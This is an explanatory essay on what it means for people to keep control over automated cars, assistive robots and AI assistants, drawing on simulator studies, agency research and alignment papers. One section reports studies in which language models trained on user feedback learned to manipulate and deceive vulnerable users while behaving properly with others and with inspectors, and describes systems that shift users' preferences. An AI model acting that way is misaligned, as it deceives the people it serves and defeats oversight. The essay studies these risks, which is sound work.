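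A rider who holds the reins tightly directs the horse closely. When he loosens them, he lets the horse choose its path but still feels its movements through the saddle and reins. If the horse is unsure where to go, it may slow down and try to involve him again. Flemisch and colleagues suggest that tight and loose reins may be the ends of a continuum, so a rider can add a little guidance without taking over the whole task.

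They propose vehicles that work in a similar way. The driver might hold a joystick that pushes back, letting him feel where the vehicle is heading, and he could take more control by gripping the joystick firmly. The vehicle would do what he wanted unless there was good reason not to, in which case it would make clear the danger and its proposed response.

In airliners, by contrast, pilots often give commands to an autopilot and watch displays, and in some aircraft the control stick gives them no feedback about what the automation is doing. Flemisch and colleagues report that pilots often ask, "What is it doing now?"

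Mecacci and Santoni de Sio complained that people who only choose a destination hold "very loose reins". The comparison with riding suggests that the bigger problem is being unable to tighten them. A rider with slack reins is still in control if he can feel what the horse is doing and tighten them in time. The taxi passenger has no way to tighten her control over how the car drives.

The model also has drawbacks. Horse and rider both need a lot of training, and the horse may stop following a rider it senses is uncertain, particularly when there is danger. A car with good cause to override its driver would also be most likely to do so when there is danger.

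### Does sharing the wheel help?

A driving simulator experiment in Suryana's (2026) doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, tested a form of control similar to holding reins. Twenty-four people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove along a country road at a fixed 50 km/h, controlling only the steering, and repeatedly had to overtake slower traffic.

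In half of the automated drives, the person and the automation turned the wheel together, and each could push against the other. In the other half, only one of them steered at a time, and the person could switch the automation off for a second by pushing the wheel firmly enough. In every automated drive, the car at some point failed to detect a motorcyclist and began to steer into the rider.

People reacted sooner when they shared the steering with the car, and they rated their control about one point higher on a ten-point scale. This fits the idea that a person who keeps some control is readier to take more. However, the experiment timed reactions by the force on the wheel, and people sharing the steering may already have been applying some, which could account for part of the difference in reaction time. Most participants were also students or academics, with little experience of automated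 cars.

Sharing the wheel made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Their written answers suggest that the situation mattered more. They felt more responsible when overtaking or when they distrusted the car, and less responsible on a straight, monotonous road. Drivers in the Tesla interviews were similarly less ready to intervene when little seemed likely to go wrong.

Suryana proposed for debate, alongside the dissertation, that operators will keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. The word "only" is too strong, since some participants felt responsible because they knew they were morally or legally accountable. But even a weaker version is a problem for anyone who relies on drivers to supervise automated cars. The better a car drives, the fewer signs of danger its driver sees, and the less ready he is when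 something does go wrong. A manufacturer could keep drivers nervous with extra warnings, but the Tesla drivers found false alarms annoying and trusted the system less because of them.

Suryana concludes that constant human vigilance is a fragile safeguard, and that developers and regulators should share responsibility with the driver. But a driver is not less responsible just because he feels less responsible. If he agreed to watch the road and looked at the scenery instead, he may be to blame for a crash because he stopped paying attention.

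### The driverless taxi and its remote staff

British law does not require a passenger in an automated taxi to monitor the driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road when nobody is controlling it or in a position to do so, but it exempts authorised vehicles whose journeys a licensed operator oversees. This exception can cover passenger services, according to the law firm Shoosmiths. Whoever put the vehicle forward for approval as self-driving, usually the manufacturer or developer, is responsible for how it drives, according to the law firm CMS's guide *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*.

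The Act puts the new offence under the heading "Road vehicles used without human control". "Control" here means roughly what it means to someone who thinks a person must steer a car to control it. A driverless taxi can be legal even though nobody controls it in this sense, because the Act relies on the licensed operator and the company responsible for the vehicle instead of a person who can take the wheel.

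A person can oversee a car's journey without driving it. In *Automated Vehicles*, Calvert, Johnsen and George describe an automated car stuck behind double-parked vehicles. It could get past by crossing a solid white line, but its safety settings prevent this. Staff at a traffic control centre can permit the car to cross in that situation, and the car does the steering.

Calvert and colleagues suggest that the person who oversees an automated car and is responsible for it could be its passenger, an employee in a control centre or, less directly, its designer. In this example, the passenger is the least plausible candidate, because she cannot give the permission even if she sees that the road ahead is clear. The employee can give it, provided that the car detects that it is stuck. If the car mistakes a flooded road for a wet one and drives on, it may never request help. The employee would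 then have to notice the danger without an alert, which the Tesla drivers found hard to keep doing.

The passenger could have some influence on the driving if the car's software took her reasons into account. Suryana's dissertation describes a software layer that checks a car's planned path against the reasons of the people involved and makes the car plan again when the match is too poor. Suryana developed it for a car overtaking a cyclist, where the cyclist's safety gets the most weight, followed by obeying the rules and then efficiency. The method also penalises giving anyone's reasons no weight.

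Under such a scheme, the car would always give some weight to a passenger's wish to hurry, but that wish might never change what the car does. Her preference would be one influence among several, whereas Pettit requires it to settle the outcome. Limiting her influence this way seems reasonable for overtaking, where the cyclist has more to lose than she does, but it would be less reasonable for choosing between two equally safe routes.

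### What the five views imply

The views disagree about the two people partly because they ask about different outcomes.

| View | Supervising driver | Taxi passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | Controls the driving while he is ready and able to intervene in time | Controls the destination by giving orders, but not the driving |
| Decisive preference | Decides how the car drives, if he can override it in time | Decides the destination within the service area, if the company cannot refuse her on a whim |
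| Following human reasons | Tesla's systems fall short, according to Suryana and colleagues | The taxi can be under human control because of people she never meets |
| Setting and reaching goals | In control of his journey if he and the car together reliably complete it | In control of her journey if the taxi reliably completes it |
| Correcting and stopping | Can brake at once, but this helps only if he notices when he should | Can ask the taxi to stop, but may not know when she needs to |

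The interviews and the simulator experiment matter most to the views on which control depends on a person's readiness. They suggest that a wheel and pedals do not by themselves keep the Tesla driver in control, because his attention lapses when the car seems to be driving well. If he is looking at the scenery when a lorry crosses the road, a defender of steering should say that he is not in control, even though his foot is near the brake.

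The findings do not show that the passenger is in control. Someone who holds the goal-based view would want to know how often driverless taxis take people safely where they asked to go, but neither study measured this. Even an excellent record would not persuade someone who thinks control requires steering, who would reply that the passenger arrived safely without controlling the driving. Both could be right, because the first view is about control of the journey and the second is about control of the car's movements.

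The requirement to be able to take over makes more sense if we apply it separately to each thing a person might control. The Tesla driver is supposed to prevent crashes, so he has to be able to take over within a second or two. Nobody relies on the passenger to prevent crashes. Like a bus passenger, she has no control over whether the taxi brakes for a lorry. Giving her a brake pedal would change little, because she would rarely be watching the road well enough to use it.

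But the passenger does claim to control where she is going, so she needs to be able to change the destination on the way. It would rarely matter if the taxi took half a minute to respond. If the taxi fixed the destination as soon as the doors closed, she would lose control of the rest of the journey, even if it took her where she had first asked to go.

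## Whether users of assistive machines feel in control, and what the feeling shows

Psychologists call the experience of causing and controlling events through one's own actions the sense of agency. People who operate a machine by hand usually have it, so a defender of steering might offer it as evidence that they are in control. But it is good evidence only if people have it when they are in control and lack it when they are not. A passenger whose taxi fixes the destination once the doors close may feel in control for the whole ride, as long as she never tries to change the destination.

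### How researchers measure the feeling

*What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes one of the two most influential theories of the feeling of control, the comparator model. A woman reaching for a cup starts with a goal. Her motor system sends a command to her muscles, her arm moves, and she sees and feels where it is. The motor system compares the arm's position with the goal and sends a new command if the two differ. Because this loop is slow to respond to errors, the system also predicts the result of each command. If what happens matches the prediction, she feels that she did it, and if not, the feeling weakens.

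According to *From action intentions to action effects*, people mostly become aware of the feeling of control when an action does not unfold as they expected. A man who pushes a joystick to the right doesn't think about control if the robot arm goes right, but he notices at once if it goes forward.

Researchers can use questionnaires to ask people how far they felt in control. *How aging shapes our sense of agency* calls what these measure the judgement of agency, and distinguishes it from a more basic feeling that researchers can only measure indirectly. They usually do so through intentional binding, the tendency to judge a voluntary action and its effect to be closer together in time than they were. For example, a woman who presses a button and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later might estimate the gap at 200 milliseconds. When the movement is involuntary, people tend to underestimate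 the gap by less, or to overestimate it.

### A robot arm with five levels of help

Collier and colleagues had 24 people use a joystick to guide a robot arm to a small can of tomato paste, in five pairs of attempts. In the second attempt of each pair, the robot's share of the steering (α in the blending formula) was 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, with a different level in each pair. Participants then filled in a questionnaire, rating statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm" on a five-point scale.

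Ratings fell as the robot's share rose, while the arm's path to the can became shorter. Across the 120 attempts, higher ratings went with longer paths (r = 0.52). Either measure accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in the other, so the trade-off is fairly loose. Some heavily assisted attempts came close to the shortest possible path and still got ratings above the midpoint. The correlation also does not show that a long path makes people feel in control, because assistance affects both.

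Collier and colleagues also looked for something that software could measure while a person is using the arm. They propose the disagreement angle:

θ = arctan2(|a_output × a_user|, a_output · a_user)

The angle between the direction the user pushes and the direction the arm moves is 0 degrees if he pushes right and the arm goes right, 90 if the arm goes straight forward, and 180 if it goes left. In keeping with the comparator model, attempts with larger average angles tended to get lower ratings. A designer could use the angle to detect when a user is losing the feeling of control. But the angle also falls to zero if a tired user gives up and pushes whichever way the arm is already going.

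It is less clear what the low ratings show about control. Even when the robot did all the steering, the arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, which also set its speed, but the person could not send it anywhere else. The software aimed for the can from the start and did not have to infer the goal, so the arm would have kept heading for the can even if a participant had begun to want a different object. The low ratings were therefore accurate, and a defender of steering can cite them. They don't count against the view that a decisive preference is enough, because the experimenters had chosen the object and the arm wasn't following the participants' preferences.

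In the second part of the study, participants used a dial to set the robot's share of control while grasping a water bottle or a golf ball on a tee. The average setting was at or near 50 per cent in 53.6 per cent of the 192 trials. The dial started each trial at 50 per cent, which may have influenced their choices, so this is weak evidence that people like to share control equally. In two-thirds of the trials, the participant did not change the setting once the trial was under way. About 20 per cent of trials were near full assistance and fewer than 5 per cent had none, so participants chose a lot of help about four times as often as no help, even though they felt less in control with it.

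Collier and colleagues recruited participants from the general population, not from people who need such arms. They warn that the findings may not apply to disabled users, who may experience agency differently.

### What disabled users prefer

In *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction* (2010), Kim, Hazlett and colleagues had ten people with spinal cord injuries use a robot arm in weekly sessions for three weeks. Without it, most of them could not pick up any of the six test objects. One group operated the arm manually, with separate commands for moving and turning the gripper. The other group clicked on an object on a screen, and the arm fetched it.

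Automatic operation was more efficient and consistent, but to the researchers' surprise it did not make people more satisfied. Collier and colleagues report that average satisfaction was higher with manual operation. No participant tried both modes, so this does not show that disabled people prefer manual operation. Kim, Knudsen and colleagues call it a small pilot study in the later journal version, *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*. With ten people in two groups, one or two enthusiasts could account for the difference. The satisfaction questionnaire also measured how the device affected people's competence, adaptability and self-esteem, rather than whether they felt in control of it.

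The people who clicked on an object chose what the arm fetched, though they did not steer it. Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, studied such choices using a robot that fed ten people with mobility impairments pieces of fruit on a fork. In the version where the robot had the least autonomy, the user chose the fruit, whether the fork went in upright or tilted, when the robot approached, and at what angle it offered the food. In other versions, the robot made one of these decisions itself, for example by approaching when its camera detected an open mouth.

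The participants had no clear preference for more robot autonomy. Eight more people judged the versions from videos. The results suggested that users may prefer the least autonomy if the robot often makes certain errors, but the differences were not statistically significant. Collier and colleagues cite the study as showing that people tended to prefer more effort and more control, but these results don't support so strong a claim.

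The robot did all the moving in every version, so the study compares ways of dividing decisions between the user and the robot. Someone who wants to say when the fork approaches her mouth wants her preference to determine the timing, and a joystick would not give her more of that.

Users may also accept worse performance to get the kind of help they like. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, four of them with spinal cord injuries, adjust how a robot arm shared control with them. All 17 settled on an arrangement. According to Collier and colleagues, the participants had tried the arrangement that performed best but chose others.

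More recent work has moved out of the laboratory. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (2025), five people with motor impairments and a community researcher on the project used a robot to eat meals of their choice in a cafeteria, an office or a conference room. The community researcher then used it at home for ten meals over five days. Things sometimes went wrong, and users responded by changing how much the robot did by itself. They therefore have a practical reason to want adjustable control, apart from how that control feels. The robot's benefits also depended on the setting, so there may be no single level of autonomy that a person prefers.

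### Help that strengthens the feeling

Assistance does not always weaken the sense of agency. Collier and colleagues cite several studies in which automation preserved or improved it, including one by Ueda, Nakashima and Kumada (2021) that varied the level of automation during a continuous action. In another, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) found that people credited themselves with improvements that came from assistance, even when they knew they were being assisted.

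The comparator model can explain some of this. When a man with a shaky hand aims for a cup and misses, he gets a result he did not predict. If software steadies the arm and he reaches the cup, the movement differs from his push but the result matches his goal. On the goal-based view, his stronger feeling of control would then be accurate, since he reaches his goals more reliably.

People tend to take credit for good results they did not produce. A user who gives a high rating for feeling in control after an assistive arm grasps a cup may have had better control, or may be wrongly taking credit for the success. To find out which, an experimenter could ask the user to go for a different cup and see whether the arm follows.

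The way a person gives commands also affects how much control they feel. *MESSPa* (2026) tested a shoulder pad for controlling a robot arm that can detach from the body. With the arm detached, people using the pad reported significantly more agency than people using a keyboard. Detaching the arm also slowed pad users less than keyboard users, so their stronger feeling of control may partly reflect better actual control.

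Users' sense of control also depends on who else is involved. In *Preserving Sense of Agency*, Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025) asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots and to rate their agency with each on a five-point scale. The user drove one robot by remote control and taught another by demonstration. A professional operated the third remotely. The fourth was fully autonomous and could start chores without being told.

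Yang and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the ratings. Compared with the robot the user drove, estimated agency was about 0.9 points lower for the robot the user taught, 1.9 points lower for the fully autonomous robot, and 2.0 points lower for the one a professional operated. Although the robot the user taught acts by itself, it lowered agency less than half as much as the robot a stranger steered. This fits Pettit's account better than the steering view, since people seem to be troubled most by somebody else deciding. When the stakes were high, as in preparing a snack for a child with allergies, participants more strongly preferred robots that gave them control. Participants were all between 18 and 34, and most were women. They had little experience with robots, so the ratings show what people expect to feel rather than what they do feel.

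### Machines that move the user's finger

A machine can also move a person's body without the person realising it. In *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) attached electrodes to twelve people's forearms and used a brief pulse to make the ring finger tap a touchscreen. Participants had to tap as soon as a target appeared. The pulse came at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target and 400 milliseconds after it. After each tap, participants rated whether they had done it, from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

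The average rating was 1.25 when the pulse came just as the target appeared, and 6.81 when it came close to the person's normal reaction time, but at that later timing the tap was no faster than usual. At timings in between, people could tap faster than they normally would and still feel responsible for the tap. The average was 5.13 for taps up to 80 milliseconds early and 1.89 for taps 160 milliseconds early. One participant said afterwards that they had not noticed the machine moving them on the trials they had rated 7.

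In a second experiment, Kasahara and colleagues gave twelve new people the pulse 160 milliseconds after the target. Participants sometimes tried to tap and sometimes relaxed and let the machine do it. The taps were about equally fast either way, which suggests that trying did not affect when the finger moved. But participants' ratings of how much in control they felt averaged 1.1 when they relaxed and were significantly higher when they tried, though still lower than for taps they made entirely by themselves.

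These people wanted to tap and their fingers tapped, but their fingers would have tapped even if they had decided not to. The participants could not find this out because Kasahara and colleagues deliberately left choice out of the study.

In *Myo Action*, Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) added a choice by asking twelve people to tap when a light was green and keep still when it was red. When every trial included a pulse, timed to arrive slightly before they would have moved, they responded correctly only about half the time, because they could rarely stop the finger from tapping on red. They rated their control, again from 1 to 7, at an average of 3.5 on green and 1.5 on red.

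Tanaka and colleagues compared this with a device that waits for the person's muscle to become active. The muscle produces an electrical signal slightly before the finger moves, and the device stimulates the same muscle about 0.3 milliseconds later. Electrical stimulation contracts a muscle faster than voluntary effort does, so in a test without red lights the finger still tapped about 23 milliseconds sooner than without help. When red lights were added and people had to choose, they responded correctly on 89 per cent of trials, and ratings rose to 5.3 on green and 6.1 on red.

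On a green light, both devices produce a quick tap that the person wanted. They differ on a red light, when one device moves the finger anyway and the other almost always leaves it alone. As with the care-home resident who always gets the tea she prefers, an observer has to see what happens when the person wants something else.

Designers can preserve the feeling of control in other ways. In *Becoming a Rapid Shooter in a Game Using Embodied Electrical Muscle Stimulation*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found that well-timed pulses sped up ten players of a shooting game with no significant drop in reported agency. Slower players benefited more when the timing was tailored to them. In *Primed Action*, Tanaka, Mathews and Lopes (2025) stimulated the brain too weakly to cause a movement. This preserved more agency than muscle stimulation did, but sped people up by only about 8 milliseconds.

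All these ratings come from questionnaires, and intentional binding, the tendency to judge an action and its result as closer together in time, may not be a more reliable measure. Nagai, Matsui and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, had 48 people use a fast clock to judge when a switch went down and when a tone followed. When they pressed the switch themselves, they judged the press 36 milliseconds later and the tone 86 milliseconds earlier than when they judged each event on its own. When an electrical pulse moved the finger, the shifts were 13 and 57 milliseconds. But they also judged the tone 72 milliseconds earlier after a tingle that moved nothing. So a large part of the effect can occur without any action, perhaps because people have learned when to expect the tone.

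Nagai and colleagues then tried six timings of the pulse with 17 people. The judged time of the press shifted significantly at only one timing, which the researchers chose as the best for preserving agency. The average shift there was 23 milliseconds. It was the same when people pressed the switch themselves and felt only a tingle, but that shift varied more from person to person and so was not significant. People rated their agency no higher at the chosen timing than at most of the others. In a later test with ten men, the chosen timing sped up their presses without significantly lowering their agency ratings, but the binding results alone are a weak basis for choosing it.

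### Deciding an outcome without feeling it

The taxi passenger gives an instruction and does not move anything herself. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, studied a very simple version of this with an online game and analysed data from 47 people. The player pressed a key, the computer said "left" or "right", and a ghost on the screen moved that way to win or lose ten points. In one condition the player chose the direction with an arrow key, and in the other the player pressed the space bar and the computer picked at random.

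Players underestimated the delay between their key press and the computer's voice, which is the usual sign of intentional binding. They did not underestimate the delay between the voice and the ghost's movement, whether or not they had chosen the direction. But when Didion and colleagues asked how far they had caused the movement, most players said they had caused it with the arrow keys and had not with the space bar.

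The players' choice determined where the ghost went only when they used the arrow keys. Their considered judgements reflected this, but the binding measure did not. So on Pettit's view, the lack of binding is no reason to doubt that a person who gives instructions is in control. The measure also has a problem, because the second delay began with the computer's voice rather than the player's own action. The lack of binding may show only that players did not feel the voice was theirs. Didion and colleagues add that the game was simple and the results may not apply to personal assistants or remote surgery.

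People can also feel control they don't have. Didion and colleagues describe a 2004 experiment by Daniel Wegner and others in which participants wore a smock and kept their arms at their sides while another person's arms reached through the sleeves from behind. Participants reported some control over these arms, especially when they heard each movement announced in advance. An AI assistant that announces its plans could have a similar effect. If the traveller reads "Booking the 9.15 to your sister's" just before the confirmation arrives, she may feel involved in the decision, even if she had no way to stop it.

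### Why the feeling matters anyway

Feeling in control is valuable to people even when it is poor evidence that they are in control. Yang and colleagues cite research that links a greater sense of control to better physical health and well-being in older adults. A household robot that did every chore correctly could still leave its owner worse off if she stopped feeling in control of her home. But the link may exist partly because people who feel in control often are in control, so a robot that gave her only the feeling might not help her as much.

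The feeling also matters because, as Collier and colleagues warn, users may misuse or abandon a machine they do not feel in control of. Feeling in control may help people learn, too. *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time* reports that people who trained with pulses timed to preserve their sense of agency reacted faster just after the device came off. The gain was about 8 milliseconds, but any lasting improvement would matter in rehabilitation, where patients hope to manage without the machine.

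People who feel that they caused something are also more likely to take responsibility for it. A person who gives an instruction may not feel that they caused the result, so Didion and colleagues suggest adding some friction to make users stop and consider their responsibility before a computer acts for them. But feeling that they are the cause can also mislead people into taking risks. Didion and colleagues mention gamblers who bet more when they place the bet themselves, although the odds are the same.

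A sudden loss of the feeling of control can be a useful warning to someone using a robot arm. If the arm heads for the wrong cup, he notices that it isn't moving the way he pushed and can push back. Most of Collier and colleagues' participants did not notice when the robot's share of the steering differed by only 10 percentage points. A designer who wanted to keep users feeling in control could therefore increase the robot's share in small steps, but a user might then not notice a mistake until the arm had closed on the wrong cup.

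## When the machine or its maker can change the wish or refuse it

A robot arm's software can take over the steering in steps too small for the user to notice. An assistant that a person uses for months might change what she wants just as gradually. It would still fulfil her wishes, but it would have helped form them. The company that makes the assistant can also make it refuse a wish that is entirely her own.

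### Why a machine might change what people want

Suppose the traveller's assistant scores points whenever she is pleased with a trip. Weekends at a chain of seaside hotels are much easier to arrange than visits to her sister, who works irregular shifts and often cancels. The assistant could score more by getting better at arranging visits, or by showing the traveller pictures of the sea until she prefers the hotels. If the pictures lead to more points, training will strengthen the habit of showing them, even if nobody programmed the assistant to do so.

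Carroll, Foote and colleagues formalise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). Training methods usually rely on one fixed reward function, a rule that gives each action a score. Carroll and colleagues instead let the scores depend on the person's state of mind, which the AI's actions can change. The same action can then have two scores, and the designer has to decide which one to use.

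In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns Bob into a believer, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary outlook. Ordinary Bob scores each showing at −100, while Bob the believer scores it at +100. If doing nothing scores zero, three showings in a row add up as follows:

| Whose scores count | Total for three showings |
|---|---|
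| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 + 100 + 100 = 300 |

A system that adds up Bob's scores as they come in will make him a believer if it plans at least three steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues think many recommender systems work roughly like this, since they count clicks as they happen. Using Bob's final scores is worse, because converting him is then worthwhile after a single step.

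Using his initial scores protects ordinary Bob, but if he is already a believer when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him one and draw him back whenever he starts to doubt. Relying on initial preferences can also make people unhappy. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

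Making the system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. A system that looked one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it would still choose clickbait, which gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find a serious flaw in each. The most cautious one lets the system act only if every version of the person it could bring about would be at least as satisfied as if it had done nothing. In Bob's case, the system would have to do nothing. A tutor that followed the rule could teach a pupil only what the pupil would welcome both before and after learning it.

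Later experiments suggest that the danger also arises outside invented examples. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An inspector who tested such a model as an ordinary user would probably find nothing wrong.

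In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Anthropic's assistant Claude. They looked for conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that were not really their own, or to actions that did not fit their values. Sharma and McCain work at Anthropic. The most common severe problem, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Some people sent messages that the AI had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

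These figures mostly measure the potential for harm, because the researchers could rarely see what users did next. The high ratings might mean that some people like to defer to an adviser. Either way, a company that trained its assistant to earn more thumbs-up ratings could end up encouraging such conversations.

### Telling persuasion from manipulation

A friend who talks the traveller into trying a hiking holiday also changes what she wants, and nobody would say she has lost control. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that people form many of their preferences through the tools they use and even the questions others ask them. A machine that people use every day will inevitably have some influence on what they want. Societies also shape preferences on purpose, for example by teaching children to be fair or discouraging adults from smoking.

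A person can be glad afterwards of an influence that was not acceptable, as Bob the believer is. Requiring the person's approval beforehand would rule out much of education and therapy. Carroll and colleagues also imagine a man who endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought, and a therapy chatbot that encourages them because it learned his preferences at the start.

Another option is to compare what the person wants now with what she would have wanted without the machine. Carroll and colleagues use this comparison to define influence, but it can't separate good influence from bad, since an excellent teacher also makes a large difference to what a student wants. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) concludes that telling legitimate from illegitimate changes in preference requires understanding what caused them.

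One practical test of the cause is whether the influence would still work if the person knew exactly what the machine was doing and why. If the assistant tells the traveller that a hiking trail passes a ruined castle, knowing that it is trying to persuade her doesn't make the castle less interesting. The seaside pictures would probably lose some of their appeal if she knew that the assistant showed them because hotels are easier to book. The test isn't perfect, since plenty of gamblers know that slot machines are designed to keep them playing and still don't stop. So it also matters whether the influence gives the person something to assess, such as a fact or an argument, and whether she can easily go back to her old habits.

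People will still disagree about particular cases. Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence in Bob's example may seem desirable if we change only the story and keep all the numbers. Suppose the system shows him exercise classes, which he dislikes until he has taken one. Many people would now approve, although the scores are the same, so no formula that uses only the scores can separate acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Kanwal and Tran want influence to be well informed, endorsed on reflection and "bounded against manipulation", but the last requirement assumes that we already know what manipulation is.

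If the assistant did manipulate the traveller into preferring hotels, her preference may still be decisive in Pettit's sense. She still chooses the trip, but the assistant has gained some control over what she prefers. A thermostat would have similar control if it could get the manager used to the cold instead of warming the office.

### Can a machine with no bad intentions narrow someone's choices?

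Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that people can lose control even to truthful machines that try to do what people intend. The paper defines agency as having several valuable goals to choose from in the future and being able to achieve them. A machine that serves only a person's present intention has no reason to protect the goals she might have later. It may even serve her intentions better if her goals become simpler and easier to predict.

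Mitelut and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of a person who repeatedly chooses among four options, all equally rewarding in the long run. How much the person values each option drifts at random, as it might through everyday experience. After 10,000 steps, the simulated person was still choosing all four about equally often. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it estimated the person valued most, and each recommendation made that option slightly more attractive. This effect was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person ended up choosing one option almost every time.

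Such a small nudge can matter because random changes largely cancel out. A value that moves one unit up or down at random 10,000 times typically ends about 100 units from where it started. A push of 1/200 of a unit in the same direction each time adds up to 50 units.

The simulation shows that this could happen, but not that it is likely. Mitelut and colleagues assumed that recommending an option makes it more attractive, and their simulated person never gets bored or hears about something better from a friend. A narrower life is also not always a loss of control, since people narrow their own options when they marry or learn a trade. The outcome is troubling because the simulated person did not choose which option to settle on. The four options were equally good, so the person settled on whichever happened to be ahead when the effects of the recommendations began to accumulate.

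As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues would have AI systems score the effect of each action on a person's future goals, separately from how well it serves her present intention. They measure her agency as a sum:

F = f(g₁) + f(g₂) + … + f(gₙ)

Each g is a goal that would be good for her, and f reflects both how good it would be and how able she is to achieve it. Suppose visiting her sister counts for 4, hiking for 3 and a weekend at home for 3, for a total of 10. If the assistant raises the first to 12 while the others fall to zero, the total rises to 12, even though she has lost two of her three goals. To prevent this, Mitelut and colleagues multiply the new value of any goal whose value has fallen by a penalty factor. But zero times any factor is still zero, so the formula does not penalise the complete loss of a goal. It would work better if the penalty depended on how much value the goal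 had lost.

A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to decide which goals are good for the traveller. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to do more of this assessment, because people often fail to notice that they are losing agency. But if she is tired of hiking and wants to sell her boots, an assistant that protected her future choices might try to talk her out of this one.

### Skills that people stop using

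Delegation can also weaken the abilities people need to choose well. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes a study of clinicians who began using AI to help find tumours. Three months later, their ability to detect tumours without it was about 6 per cent lower. In another experiment, the 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. Another study found that people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards the ones it suggested.

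Bengio and colleagues caution that this research is at an early stage, with little evidence about long-term effects. In a survey of 666 people, those who used AI tools more heavily rated their own critical thinking lower, but this does not show that the tools caused the difference.

The best reply is that people have always delegated and often gained by it. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, but Sharma and colleagues say that relying on GPS does not make drivers less empowered. Bengio and colleagues accept that handing over mental work can free people's attention for other things. AI can also make new goals possible. Chin and colleagues give the example of a small manufacturer that can now put animated product instructions on its website, which it could not have afforded before.

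This reply works for many skills but not all. If the traveller forgets how to read a railway timetable, she can still decide where to go and notice if she ends up somewhere else. The clinicians are in a worse position, because the skill that declined is the one they need to catch the AI's mistakes. The traveller would be in a similar position if she got out of the habit of thinking about what to do with a free weekend, because she would get less practice at choosing even though she had more time for it.

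### What the maker can change

Even a user with settled wishes and good judgement depends on the company that makes her assistant, because the company can alter, restrict or withdraw it. Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 complaint by Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chip company AMD, about an update to Claude that February. Her team had the same goals and put in the same effort as before, but Claude used 80 times as many requests and produced worse results.

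A US court case shows that large institutions also worry about a maker changing what its machine will do. In February 2026, the government designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in a dispute over the company's concerns that the military could use its products for mass surveillance or autonomous armed drones. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge by two votes to one on 25 September. The ruling lets the Defense Department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in the department's work. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it performing functions that the department considers necessary and authorised by contract.

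Anthropic disagrees with the decision. In a case about a different rule, a federal judge in California had found that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism.

The majority's reasoning resembles Pettit's point about favour, since the Pentagon feared what Anthropic had the power to do. But the Pentagon is much better placed than most users, because it can stop using Claude and find another supplier. A paralysed man whose robot arm stops working after an update may have no other way to eat.

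There is a strong case for letting makers keep some of this power, because a user's wish can endanger people who have no say in it. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A model that refuses such help rightly gives its user less control. Makers also need to be able to change an assistant to repair it. If a company discovered that its assistant had learned to manipulate 2 per cent of its users, those users would be worse off if nobody could alter it.

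Power over people does not always disempower them. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where. The players agree to this, and it serves their interests. A maker is most like the coach when it announces its limits in advance and sticks to them. The traveller can plan around an assistant that never books flights, just as a taxi passenger can plan around a law against stopping at bus stops, but she can't do so if the limit appears without warning or if the maker hides it because it serves the maker's profits.

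Announcing the limits in advance leaves open who should set them. In the Pentagon case, both sides could appeal to other people's safety. Anthropic was concerned about surveillance and armed drones, and the government about national security. From a theory of control, we can conclude that whoever sets the limits has some control over what the military does with Claude. Whether a company, a government department or a legislature should set them is a question about legitimate authority.

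### When everyone gets what they asked for

Many people can each get their wish and together lose control of something they care about. Suppose everyone in a town tells an assistant to buy groceries at the lowest price. The assistants buy from cheaper sellers elsewhere, and the town's market closes for lack of customers. Most residents might have paid a little more to keep it open, but no single order decided whether it would close.

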